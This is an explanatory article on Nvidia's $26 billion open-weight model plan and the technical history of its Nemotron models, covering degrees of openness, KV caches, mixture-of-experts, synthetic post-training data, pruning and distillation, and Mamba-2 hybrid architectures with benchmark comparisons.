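# Nvidia's $26 billion open-model plan and Nemotron 3 Super

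## What open-weight models are and how they are built

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips on which large AI models run, also builds AI models. On 11 March 2026, WIRED magazine reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The figure came from a 2025 financial filing, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plan to WIRED in interviews, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. On the same day, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model for AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps. *Nvidia Confirms Building AI Models That Compete With Its Own Biggest Customers* (Malik, 2026) described it as the company's most capable open-weight model to date, but Nvidia has since announced Nemotron 4 Super, as *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington,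 including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reported on 3 December.

### Degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that computes with them. Training sets these numbers, which hold everything the model has learned.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the file to itself. People use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, through a chat application or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers use the API to fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. The developer can watch for misuse and fix a fault for every user at once. It can also raise the price or retire the model, and customers' text has to leave their own computers.

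The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Users can run the model on their own machines, study it, fine-tune it for legal drafting or for a language that few models handle well, and share the altered version. The OECD's *AI openness* points out that hospitals and defence ministries have a particular interest in running models themselves, because they are often not allowed to send data to third parties. But the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction, and a user with bad intentions can train the safeguards away, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Publishing weights also earns little directly. Open models account for 20% of usage by volume of text but 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

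Someone who has only a model's weights cannot check which texts it was trained on, or change the mix and retrain it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, argues that users therefore cannot fully audit, adapt or secure the model. If the developer also publishes its data and its recipes (the training code, with all its settings), outsiders can in principle do these things. Few could afford to repeat the whole process, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most users benefit mainly from inspecting the data and reusing parts of the recipe for smaller projects.

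The word "open" has been used for all of these arrangements, so in May the G7's digital and technology ministers (2026) proposed a four-step scale to distinguish them. The table adds closed models for comparison.

| Kind of release | What the developer provides | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an application or API | Send requests; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers |
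| Weights available | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence with restrictions | Run and adapt the model within limits on, for example, commercial use or country |
| Open weights | Weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence | Run, inspect, modify and redistribute the model freely |
| Open source | The same, plus training code and the training data, or a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot share | Examine and rework the training |
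| Open source with open data | The same, with all the training data | Repeat the training from the start |

"Open-weight" usually refers to every row of the table except the first, whatever the licence and whether or not the data are public. Most developers of open-weight models release only the weights. With Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia also published training recipes and more than 10 trillion tokens of data. In the white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release all the data for which it holds redistribution rights, rather than all the data it used.

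### Training a model and running it

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

The parameters start as more or less random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly, but developers have not yet trained it to follow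 instructions or to stop when it has answered a question.

Nvidia's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* describes two steps of post-training, both common in the industry. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the form of a good response by imitating example answers. Developers often take these examples from another model, called the teacher, because human experts are slower and more expensive. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method works best for tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must pass tests.

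Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but they must fit in the memory of the chips running the model, which limits who can run it in practice. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, 120 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing each parameter in four bits (half a byte) shrinks the file to a little over 60 gigabytes, which is one reason Nvidia is interested in four-bit arithmetic.

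### Attention and the memory it needs

Nearly all current language models build on the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, which lets the model use information from earlier in the text. In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka explains attention with three sets of numbers that the model computes for every token. The query represents the information to look for in the earlier text, the key represents what kind of information a token carries, and the value is the information itself. To process a new token, the model compares its query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. In the sentence "The technician restarted the server because it had frozen", the query for "it" should match the key for "server" better than the key for "technician",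 so the blend will consist mostly of information about the server. Many layers repeat this operation, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Every further token needs the keys and values of everything before it. Computing them afresh each time would be wasteful, so the software stores them, in what engineers call the KV cache (K for keys, V for values). Its size follows from a simple product, which Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works out for Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. That model has 80 layers. Each layer stores, for every token, 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers apiece, at two bytes per number:

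2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache takes up a third of a megabyte per token, so it reaches 42 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. At a million tokens it reaches 328 gigabytes, which is more than the memory of four H100 chips and more than twice the size of the model's weights.

The cache takes up memory and also slows the model down. To write one token, the chip has to read the weights and the entire cache from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. Singh calculates that an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but writing text for one user requires only about one operation per byte. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip can read the weights once for all of them. It still has to read a separate cache for each user, because each has a different text. Longer texts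 therefore reduce throughput, the number of tokens the system produces per second, because the chip spends more of its time reading caches and the operator gains less by adding users.

One solution is to store less. Before attention, translation software compressed each source sentence into a fixed-size summary, which had too little room for the details of long sentences. Attention solved that problem by keeping everything. Raschka describes a number of recent models that partly return to the older approach. Most of their layers keep a running summary that never grows, and a few attention layers look up exact details. Nemotron 3 Super is one of these hybrid models, and its summarising layers are called Mamba-2 layers.

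### Total and active parameters

Attention accounts for only part of a model's parameters. Most of the others are in blocks that process each token separately, and a conventional, "dense" model uses all of them for every token. The model performs about two operations per parameter per token, so one ten times the size needs about ten times as much computation to run.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The designer splits the large blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters that every token passes through, plus 16 experts of 1 billion each, and the router chooses two experts per token. The total is 2 + 16 = 18 billion parameters, but the active parameters, those used for a given token,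 number 2 + 2 = 4 billion. Each token takes about 8 billion operations, compared with 36 billion for a dense model of the same total size.

This does not reduce the memory needed. The next token may go to two other experts, so all 18 billion parameters have to stay loaded, which takes 36 gigabytes at two bytes each. A mixture of experts is therefore better suited to an operator with plenty of memory and many requests to answer than to someone running a model on a laptop. The name is also misleading, because nobody assigns a subject to each expert and the division of labour emerges in training. A real model has a separate set of experts in each of many layers, and it selects experts again at every layer.

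The same arithmetic applies to real models, with larger numbers. One that Nvidia trained for a comparison in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* had 128 experts and used 6 of them for each token, which made 8.09 billion of its 72.6 billion parameters active. That is about 11% of the parameters, though under 5% of the experts, because attention and the other shared parts run for every token. Nvidia says Nemotron 3 Super uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters at a time, or a tenth. The active count is the better guide to how much computation a token takes, and the total is the better guide to how much memory an operator needs.

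### Why agents make the cost of a token matter

An agent consists of a model and software that gives it tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a place to keep notes. If the model is asked to repair a faulty program, it might first write a command that lists the files. The software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next command, and the process repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Many current models also write out their reasoning before each action, which makes the text longer.

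The model keeps no memory between these steps, so the software resends the whole history each time. If the hypothetical model above works as an agent for 20 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, the finished text is 40,000 tokens long. But the model receives 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on up to 40,000 at the last, for a total of 420,000. With 4 billion active parameters, it does less than a quarter of the arithmetic on those tokens that a dense model with 18 billion parameters would do.

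Nvidia says that multi-agent systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat because they resend their histories. That figure is an upper bound from a company that sells hardware, and the cost does not necessarily rise in proportion. With prefix caching, which Singh discusses, a server keeps the KV cache from one step to the next and processes only the new tokens. This reduces computation but uses more memory, and a long-running agent needs a large cache for as long as it works.

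An expensive model is affordable for a single chatbot question, but a company whose agents run all day has to consider which steps need one. For programming, Nvidia recommends the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano for simple changes, Nemotron 3 Super for complex ones that require a deeper understanding of the code, and other companies' proprietary models for expert-level work.

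## Nvidia's first Nemotron models, 2023 to early 2025

Nvidia began the Nemotron family, which includes Nemotron 3 Super, in November 2023 and has used some of the family's names twice. "Nemotron-3" originally meant a set of models with 8 billion parameters that could process 4,096 tokens at a time. The Nemotron 3 generation of December 2025 has a different design and can process up to a million, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*. "Nemotron-4" meant two models from 2024, with 15 billion and 340 billion parameters. Nemotron 4, without the hyphen, is a separate generation that Nvidia announced plans for in March 2026.

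Older Nemotron names usually contain a parameter count, while newer ones contain a size word (Nano, Super or Ultra). But Nvidia was already using the size words for its Llama Nemotron models in 2025. *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs* (Kantrowitz, 2025) mentions a Nemotron Ultra with 253 billion parameters, which is a reworked version of Meta's Llama, not Nemotron 3 Ultra.

| Family | Date | Parameters | Nvidia's training tokens |
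|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 | November 2023 | 8 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| Nemotron-4 | February and June 2024 | 15 billion; 340 billion | 8 trillion; 9 trillion |
| Minitron | July 2024 | 4 billion; 8 billion | 94 billion each, after cutting down the 15-billion model |
| Llama Nemotron | Spring 2025 | 8, 49 and 253 billion | 40 billion (Super) and 153 billion (Ultra) before post-training, on top of Meta's own training |

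### Megatron

Nvidia began its research on large language models to show that its hardware could train them. Bryan Catanzaro, one of the vice presidents in charge of Nemotron, recalls in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that when the transformer appeared in 2017, some companies claimed nobody could train large transformers on Nvidia hardware. He named his group's project Megatron, after the "biggest and baddest" of the Transformers toy robots.

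The main obstacle was memory. During training, chips have to store the model's weights and, for each weight, several other numbers that the algorithm uses to adjust it. Developers usually gave each chip a full copy of the model and a different batch of text, which stops working once a copy no longer fits on a chip. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) therefore split individual layers across chips.

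Their method divides the work within each layer among several chips. A layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, multiplies the token's numbers by a large table of weights, applies a simple function to each result and multiplies the results by a second table. Each chip receives some columns of the first table and the matching rows of the second. It can then do all three steps alone, and the chips exchange data only at the end, to add up their partial results. Attention is even easier to divide, because each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side.

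The team trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 chips, splitting each copy of the model across eight of them. Together, the chips ran at about three quarters of 512 times the speed of a single chip. Nvidia used the same eight-way split for both Nemotron-4 models. For the larger one, it also divided the layers among 12 groups of chips, so each copy occupied 96 chips.

### Nemotron-3 8B and Nemotron-4 15B

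Nvidia's 2023 models were meant for companies that wanted to build their own chatbots. Nvidia offered a base model for further training, three chat versions and one version for answering questions using a company's documents, along with NeMo, its software for customising them. Microsoft (2023) added the models to its Azure cloud, where Nvidia's Manuvir Das promised business developers the easiest path to training and running language models. Training the base model took 19 days on 1,024 A100 chips, according to Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-8B-Base-4k*.

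The family's most distinctive method was SteerLM, used in one of the chat versions. Developers normally set a model's style during training. Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-8B-Chat-SteerLM* (2023) explains that SteerLM let users specify the quality, helpfulness or toxicity they wanted while the model was running. A game studio and a bank could therefore use the same weights, with the studio allowing more toxicity in a villain than the bank would allow in its help desk.

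Nvidia designed Nemotron-4 15B to be the best general-purpose model that fits on one A100 or H100. *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier findings that, for a given amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more text can beat a larger one trained on less. In the report's example, a model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens did better than one with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The smaller model also costs less to run. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 15B on more than 500 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the smaller model in the example.

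The team also changed the mix of text at the end of pretraining. After 8 trillion tokens, it briefly continued training with a larger share of text from the best sources, some question-and-answer examples and more material in areas where the model was weak. During this phase, it rapidly reduced the size of each adjustment to the weights. Parmar and colleagues report that these changes greatly improved the model.

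About 15% of the training text was in 53 languages other than English. The model scored 50.5 on a question-answering test in eight languages, compared with 45.7 for a Google model four times its size. It was weaker at school mathematics, scoring 46%, while a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 60%.

### Nemotron-4 340B and synthetic data

Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, largely to generate post-training examples for smaller models. The licence let users distribute and use the model's outputs. It came as a base model, an instruct model that answers requests, and a reward model that grades answers. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia also used generated examples to post-train the instruct model.

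To make the reward model, Nvidia replaced the base model's final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that scores answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It trained this model on 10,000 examples that people had rated. A weighted sum of the scores gives an overall grade. Scoring verbosity separately makes the model less likely to rate a long but useless answer as helpful.

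The process had four steps:

1. **Prompts.** A chat model lists broad topics and then narrower ones, about 3,000 in all with those that people added. It writes a question or task for each and then makes it more specific. Lists of keywords do the same job for mathematics and programming. Some prompts include a condition that a program can check, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs. Nvidia also mixed in requests from real users.
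2. **Conversations.** An instruct model answers the prompt. It then plays the user, with an assigned personality, and the assistant again, until the conversation has three turns.
3. **Filtering.** The reward model grades the conversations, and the software discards any below a threshold. The rest serve for supervised fine-tuning.
4. **Preference pairs.** Several models answer the same prompt. Where there is a known solution or a checkable condition, a program picks out a correct answer and an incorrect one. Elsewhere the reward model grades the answers, and the software pairs a better one with a worse one.

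At first, Nvidia used an ordinary language model to choose between answers. On difficult pairs, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. The instruct model also learns from the reward model's errors on the remaining 13%.

Over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training was synthetic. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, including the 10,000 for the reward model. The percentage excludes pretraining, for which Nvidia used web pages, news, books, scientific papers and code.

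The instruct model could not generate its own first training examples, so Nvidia generated them with Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Nvidia used these examples to train an unfinished version of Nemotron-4 340B, which turned out better than Mixtral and generated the next round of data. A model can surpass the one that generated its training examples because it is built on a stronger base model, and the examples mainly teach it how to respond.

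Nvidia also changed how the model learned from the pairs. A common algorithm, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, regardless of how close they are in quality. The model may therefore unlearn a good answer that ranked second. Nvidia's alternative, reward-aware preference optimisation, is designed to produce a large difference in probability only where the reward model gives the two answers very different scores. Three rounds of it raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction from 61.7% to 79.9%.

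The finished model was competitive with the open models of mid-2024, though not on every test. On one programming test it solved 73% of the problems, while Meta's Llama 3 70B, a fifth of its size, solved 82%. Nemotron-4 340B is also a dense model, which means it uses all 340 billion parameters for every token. Each token therefore takes about 28 times as much arithmetic as in Nemotron 3 Super, which uses 12 billion.

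### Minitron: making small models from large ones

Developers often offer a model in several sizes and train each from scratch. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) trained only the largest model and cut it down to make the smaller ones. They ran 1,024 text samples through Nemotron-4 15B and measured how strongly each part of the model responded, from attention heads to single neurons. They then removed the parts that responded most weakly, a step called pruning. The resulting smaller model performs badly until it is trained further.

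For that training they used distillation, in which the original model acts as teacher. Suppose a text reads "She poured a cup of" and the next word is "tea". Ordinary pretraining rewards the model only for predicting "tea". A teacher might give "tea" 60%, "coffee" 35% and everything else 5%, and the student learns to reproduce all these probabilities. The student therefore gets much more information from each token, including that "coffee" was also likely.

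The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, Minitron 8B, scored 63.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after retraining on 94 billion tokens. Nemotron-3 8B had scored 54.7% after training on 3.8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Minitron retained what its parent model had learned from 8 trillion tokens of newer data.

In a more informative test of 4-billion-parameter models using equal computation, pruning improved scores on this exam only when combined with distillation. A model trained from scratch scored 24.4% and a pruned model with ordinary retraining scored 24.6%, both about what guessing would give. With distillation, the pruned model scored 37.8%, or 42.5% when the team pruned in two stages, through the 8-billion-parameter model.

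Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that the method reduces the compute needed to train a family of three models by a factor of 1.8. The saving is no larger because the 15-billion-parameter model still has to be trained, and it accounts for more than half of the original compute. Another developer can supply the larger model. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how Nvidia halved the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the method to a Polish model.

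### Llama Nemotron

Jonathan Cohen, a vice president of applied research at Nvidia, said on the company's podcast that its researchers often try out an idea on whichever open-weight model suits it best. In October 2024 Nvidia released a version of Llama 3.1 70B with its own post-training. The following spring it also rebuilt the network. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three models: Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama) and Ultra (253 billion, from a 405-billion-parameter Llama). Nvidia designed them to reason at length, as agents often must, without becoming too expensive to run.

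Nvidia redesigned the two larger models with Puzzle, a system that searches for a network architecture automatically. For every layer, Puzzle prepares substitutes that need fewer computing resources. Some have no attention, which also eliminates that layer's share of the KV cache, and others have a feed-forward block cut to as little as a tenth of its original width. Puzzle trains each substitute separately to imitate the original, then records how well the substitute does so and how many resources it needs.

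An optimisation program then picks one version of each layer to maximise quality within set limits on memory and speed. Trying every combination would be impractical, because a model with 80 layers and ten versions of each has 10 to the power of 80 possible networks. Nvidia had trained the layers separately, so it then trained the assembled model by distillation to make them work together.

On a single H100, Super produced five times as many tokens per second as the Llama model it was derived from. In Nvidia's fairer comparison, with Llama in its best configuration on four chips, Super was still at least 2.17 times as fast. Ultra, which fits on eight H100s, nearly matched the much larger model it was derived from on MMLU before post-training (88.1% against 88.6%) and beat it on a mathematics test.

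Operators could also turn the models' reasoning on or off by writing "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. To train the models to do this, Nvidia paired two answers to the same question. The answer labeled "on" contained long reasoning, usually from R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, while a Llama-based model gave a direct answer for "off". Ultra solved 72.5% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition with reasoning on and 16.7% with it off. The setting made almost no difference on a test of following instructions, so operators could turn reasoning off for such work and use fewer tokens.

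After supervised fine-tuning to imitate R1, Ultra scored 66.4% on a set of very difficult science questions, below R1's 71.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised Ultra's score to 76.0% and took about 140,000 chip-hours. Nvidia gave only Ultra this reasoning training because computing resources were limited and smaller models had gained less from it than from imitation in early experiments. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra as the most intelligent open model.

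### Back to training from scratch

Nvidia's best open model was thus a modified version of Meta's Llama that had learned to reason largely from a Chinese model. Nvidia published its own post-training data but could not publish the text on which Meta had trained Llama. Puzzle could remove or shrink parts of the network, but it still started from Meta's design.

The work inside Nvidia was also scattered. Catanzaro told Interconnects that one group would have a model and another a dataset, that the groups sometimes didn't acknowledge each other in their papers, and that each project needed its own chips. He dates the decision to join forces to roughly the year and a half before January 2026. By that January, about 500 people were working on Nemotron nearly full-time.

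Nvidia had pretrained its own models in 2023 and 2024, chiefly to give business customers a starting point and to generate training data. In spring 2025 it returned to pretraining with Nemotron-H, its first model family to combine attention with Mamba layers. The last 88 billion tokens of Ultra's pretraining came from the dataset Nvidia had built for Nemotron-H.

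## The 2025 redesign that led to Nemotron 3

Nvidia designed Nemotron-H for long reasoning, in which a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. In a Transformer, attention makes each of those tokens take slightly more work than the last. *Nemotron-H* (2025) argues that this can limit a model's intelligence as well as its speed. Nvidia replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, whose memory stays the same size however long the text becomes.

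### How a Mamba-2 layer works

Mamba-2 belongs to a group of designs called state-space models. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, define its core with two equations, in which t is the position of the current token:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

- x_t is the input, one number from the model's representation of the token.
- h_t is the state, a list of N numbers that summarises the text so far.
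- A_t is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old state survives.
- B_t is a list of N numbers that determines where in the state the input goes.
- C_t is a list of N numbers that determines which parts of the state the layer reads.
- y_t is the output, the sum of the state's numbers weighted by C_t.

Suppose the state has two numbers and A is always 0.9. The first token writes its input, 5, to the first position, so the state is (5, 0). The second token writes 3 to the second position. The old state shrinks by a tenth, which gives (4.5, 3), and reading the first position still returns something close to the original 5. But if a third token writes 2 to the first position, the state becomes (6.05, 2.7), and the layer can no longer separate the first token's contribution from the third's.

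The layer calculates new values of A, B and C from each token, so it can learn to store a name and ignore a filler word. Earlier state-space models used the same values for every token and did much worse on language.

Multiplying out the equations shows that the layer closely resembles attention. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weight of an earlier input x_j is the match between C_t and B_j, multiplied by every A since then. C therefore acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value. Unlike in attention, the weights need not add up to one, and older inputs fade unless A stays at 1.

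This resemblance makes training faster. Processing a text one token at a time would leave a chip's matrix-multiplication circuits idle, so Dao and Gu split the text into blocks and use the attention-like form to process many tokens at once. Their program became faster than an optimised attention program on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and was six times as fast at 16,000. When the trained model generates text, it uses the two equations and needs only the latest state.

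In Nemotron-H's 8-billion-parameter model, each Mamba-2 layer runs 8,192 of these calculations in parallel with N = 128, so its state contains about a million numbers. An attention layer in the same model stores 2,048 numbers per token, so after 512 tokens its cache is as large as the Mamba-2 state, and after 128,000 tokens it is 250 times as large.

### What the state forgets

Before the redesign, Nvidia tested what it would lose by giving up attention. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a Transformer, a model with only Mamba-2 layers and a hybrid. Each had about 8 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba's inventors, Dao and Gu, co-wrote the paper, so the test was not independent, but it did expose a serious weakness in Mamba.

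The researchers gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. The Transformer was almost always correct with phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. The pure Mamba-2 model began to fail at about 1,000 tokens. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which the researchers called "fuzzy memory". A Mamba-2 layer has to select what to keep before the question arrives, while attention can go back to the earlier text. In an earlier round of training, naming the person before the phone book helped, but the model still made mistakes.

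The same weakness hurt the pure Mamba-2 model on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, it scored 29%, close to guessing, while the Transformer scored 46%. When the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the two models scored about the same. Mamba-2 had learned the facts but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. Training on 3.5 trillion tokens reduced the gap to 1.4 points.

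Adding a few attention layers largely solved the problem. Small trial models predicted most accurately when about 8% of their layers were attention layers. The 8-billion-parameter hybrid had 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers. It answered phone-book questions perfectly up to 5,500 tokens, longer than the texts it was trained on, and beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Waleffe and colleagues predicted it would write nearly eight times as fast as the Transformer in long texts.

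The hybrid still had trouble with questions that require facts from several documents. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, it scored 41.9 on one such test, HotpotQA, compared with 48.2 for the Transformer. The researchers suspected that irrelevant documents had disrupted its internal state. But on another version of HotpotQA, with different filler text, the hybrid did slightly better than the Transformer.

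### Nemotron-H and a Transformer trained on the same data

Nvidia used this design for Nemotron-H in 2025, with far more training. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and a 56-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion. In the smaller model, 4 of the 52 layers are attention layers, compared with 10 of 118 in the larger one. Nvidia also cut the larger model to 47 billion parameters and removed half of its attention layers, with little loss of accuracy.

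To isolate the effect of the design, Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter Transformer on the same data as the smaller hybrid. The hybrid scored higher on 8 of 15 tests according to the paper's table, or 7 according to its text. The Transformer did better on all four math and science tests, while the hybrid did better on all five common-sense tests. The hybrid averaged 64.0 and the Transformer 63.7. The hybrid no longer had the clear lead it had in the 2024 study, but similar scores are enough to justify the design if the hybrid is faster.

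Nvidia compared Nemotron-H's speed with that of other companies' models but did not publish a comparison for this pair. The tests used inputs of 65,536 tokens and outputs of 1,024, which favour a model with a small cache. The 8-billion-parameter hybrid produced 1.8 times as many tokens per second as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and 3 times as many as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The 56-billion-parameter hybrid was 2.4 times as fast per chip as Transformers with 70 and 72 billion parameters, partly because it is smaller. The hybrids ran on different software from the Transformers. Nvidia described its software for the hybrids as an early version and expected it to get faster, so the software difference may have understated their advantage.

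### Independent tests of hybrids

Other researchers have since found that hybrids can match or outperform Transformers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with Olmo 3, a Transformer of the same size. The hybrid needed significantly fewer training tokens to reach the same MMLU score. It also did better at long lengths on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding and tracking facts in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, however, the hybrid scored 76.9 or 85.0 depending on how the researchers had adapted it to long texts, so a gap of a few points on RULER may have little to do with a model's design.

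*Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes the Ring-linear models, also found that hybrids predicted text better than models with standard attention in every layer, given the same amount of training computation. The larger Ring-linear model has one standard attention layer for every seven layers of linear attention, which is related to Mamba-2.

The number of attention layers mainly affects recall. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025), RULER scores rose steadily with the number of attention layers kept, while common-sense scores hardly changed. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six summarising layers for each attention layer. Nvidia's 8% figure isn't directly comparable with that ratio, because Nvidia includes feed-forward layers in the total. The smaller Nemotron-H has six Mamba-2 layers per attention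 layer, which is just within the recommended range.

The most important criticism is that standard tests can miss poor recall. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models at Meta on Nvidia's public web data. Models with no attention could match or beat Transformers on the average of 13 standard tests, but all of them were worse than Transformers of the same size at finding a person's birth year in a text of only 500 tokens. Most of the 15 tests in Nvidia's Nemotron-H comparison are of the same kind, so they could easily have missed a recall problem. Nvidia did test recall in an earlier pair of 8-billion-parameter models and reported similar RULER results at 131,072 tokens, but it did not publish the scores.

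Allen-Zhu also questions the choice of Mamba-2. A simpler layer did better than it once he added small connections between neighbouring tokens. But he did not test hybrids, and *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* found that the layer that works best on its own is not necessarily the best in a hybrid.

There is therefore good evidence that hybrids with enough attention layers can match Transformers at 7 to 8 billion parameters. For its next two models, Nvidia published comparisons only with other companies' models, which differ in training data and methods as well as architecture.

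### Nemotron Nano 2

In August 2025 Nvidia applied the design to a small reasoning model. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, with 6 attention layers, 28 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers. Nvidia wanted the model to handle 128,000 tokens on a single A10G, a cheaper data-centre chip with about 22 gigabytes of memory, but the weights alone needed slightly more memory than that.

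Nvidia therefore cut the model to 9 billion parameters with the Minitron method. The final model has 56 layers, 4 of which are attention layers. Cutting it to 52 layers would have reduced average accuracy on reasoning tests from 51.5% to 44.9% after a short retraining.

Before the cut, the model beat the slightly larger Qwen3-14B on a 2025 mathematics competition (76.3% against 66.6%) and on RULER at 128,000 tokens (83.4 against 73.6). It did worse on scientific programming (18.8% against 26.0%) and on a chat test. The 9-billion-parameter version produced three to six times as many tokens per second as Qwen3-8B when writing long answers on an A10G. The weights leave little room for caches on such a small chip, so a model with small caches can process many more texts at once.

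Users can also limit how many tokens the model uses for reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. At first, the model often continued reasoning in its answer. Nvidia fixed this by including examples with shortened reasoning in about 5% of the post-training data.

### Nemotron 3 Nano and the plans for larger models

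Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family on 15 December 2025 and released its smallest member, Nemotron 3 Nano. The model has 52 layers, 6 of which are attention layers, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. The main change is that a mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward layer. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the router chooses 6 of 128 experts for each token, and two further experts process every token. The model has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active. Nvidia reports better accuracy than Nano 2 with less than half as many active parameters.

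The KV cache is small because the model has few attention layers, and each of them stores only 2 keys and 2 values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache grows by

2 × 6 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 6,144 bytes per token

A text of a million tokens, the longest the model supports, needs about 6 gigabytes, compared with 328 gigabytes for Llama-3-70B. Transformers usually also need a method for encoding each token's position, and these methods often work poorly on texts longer than those in training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* explains that Nemotron 3 doesn't use one because its Mamba-2 layers already provide information about token order.

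Nano was also the first model Nvidia trained on all its reinforcement-learning tasks at once, from competition mathematics to using office software. When Nvidia trained on one kind of task at a time, the model often lost other skills permanently. In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained Nano on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and several Chinese models. Nvidia found that some of its teacher models occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives, so it filtered out examples with phrases such as "our party".

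Nvidia compared Nano with two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the latter of which has nearly the same total and active size as Nano. Nvidia took some of the two models' scores from their developers and others from Artificial Analysis or its own tests.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, no tools) | 89.1 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
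| Science questions (GPQA, no tools) | 73.0 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench) | 38.8 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Finding facts in a million tokens (RULER) | 86.3 | 77.5 | Not supported |
| Reasoning over long texts (AA-LCR) | 35.9 | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMLU-ProX) | 59.5 | 77.6 | 69.1 |

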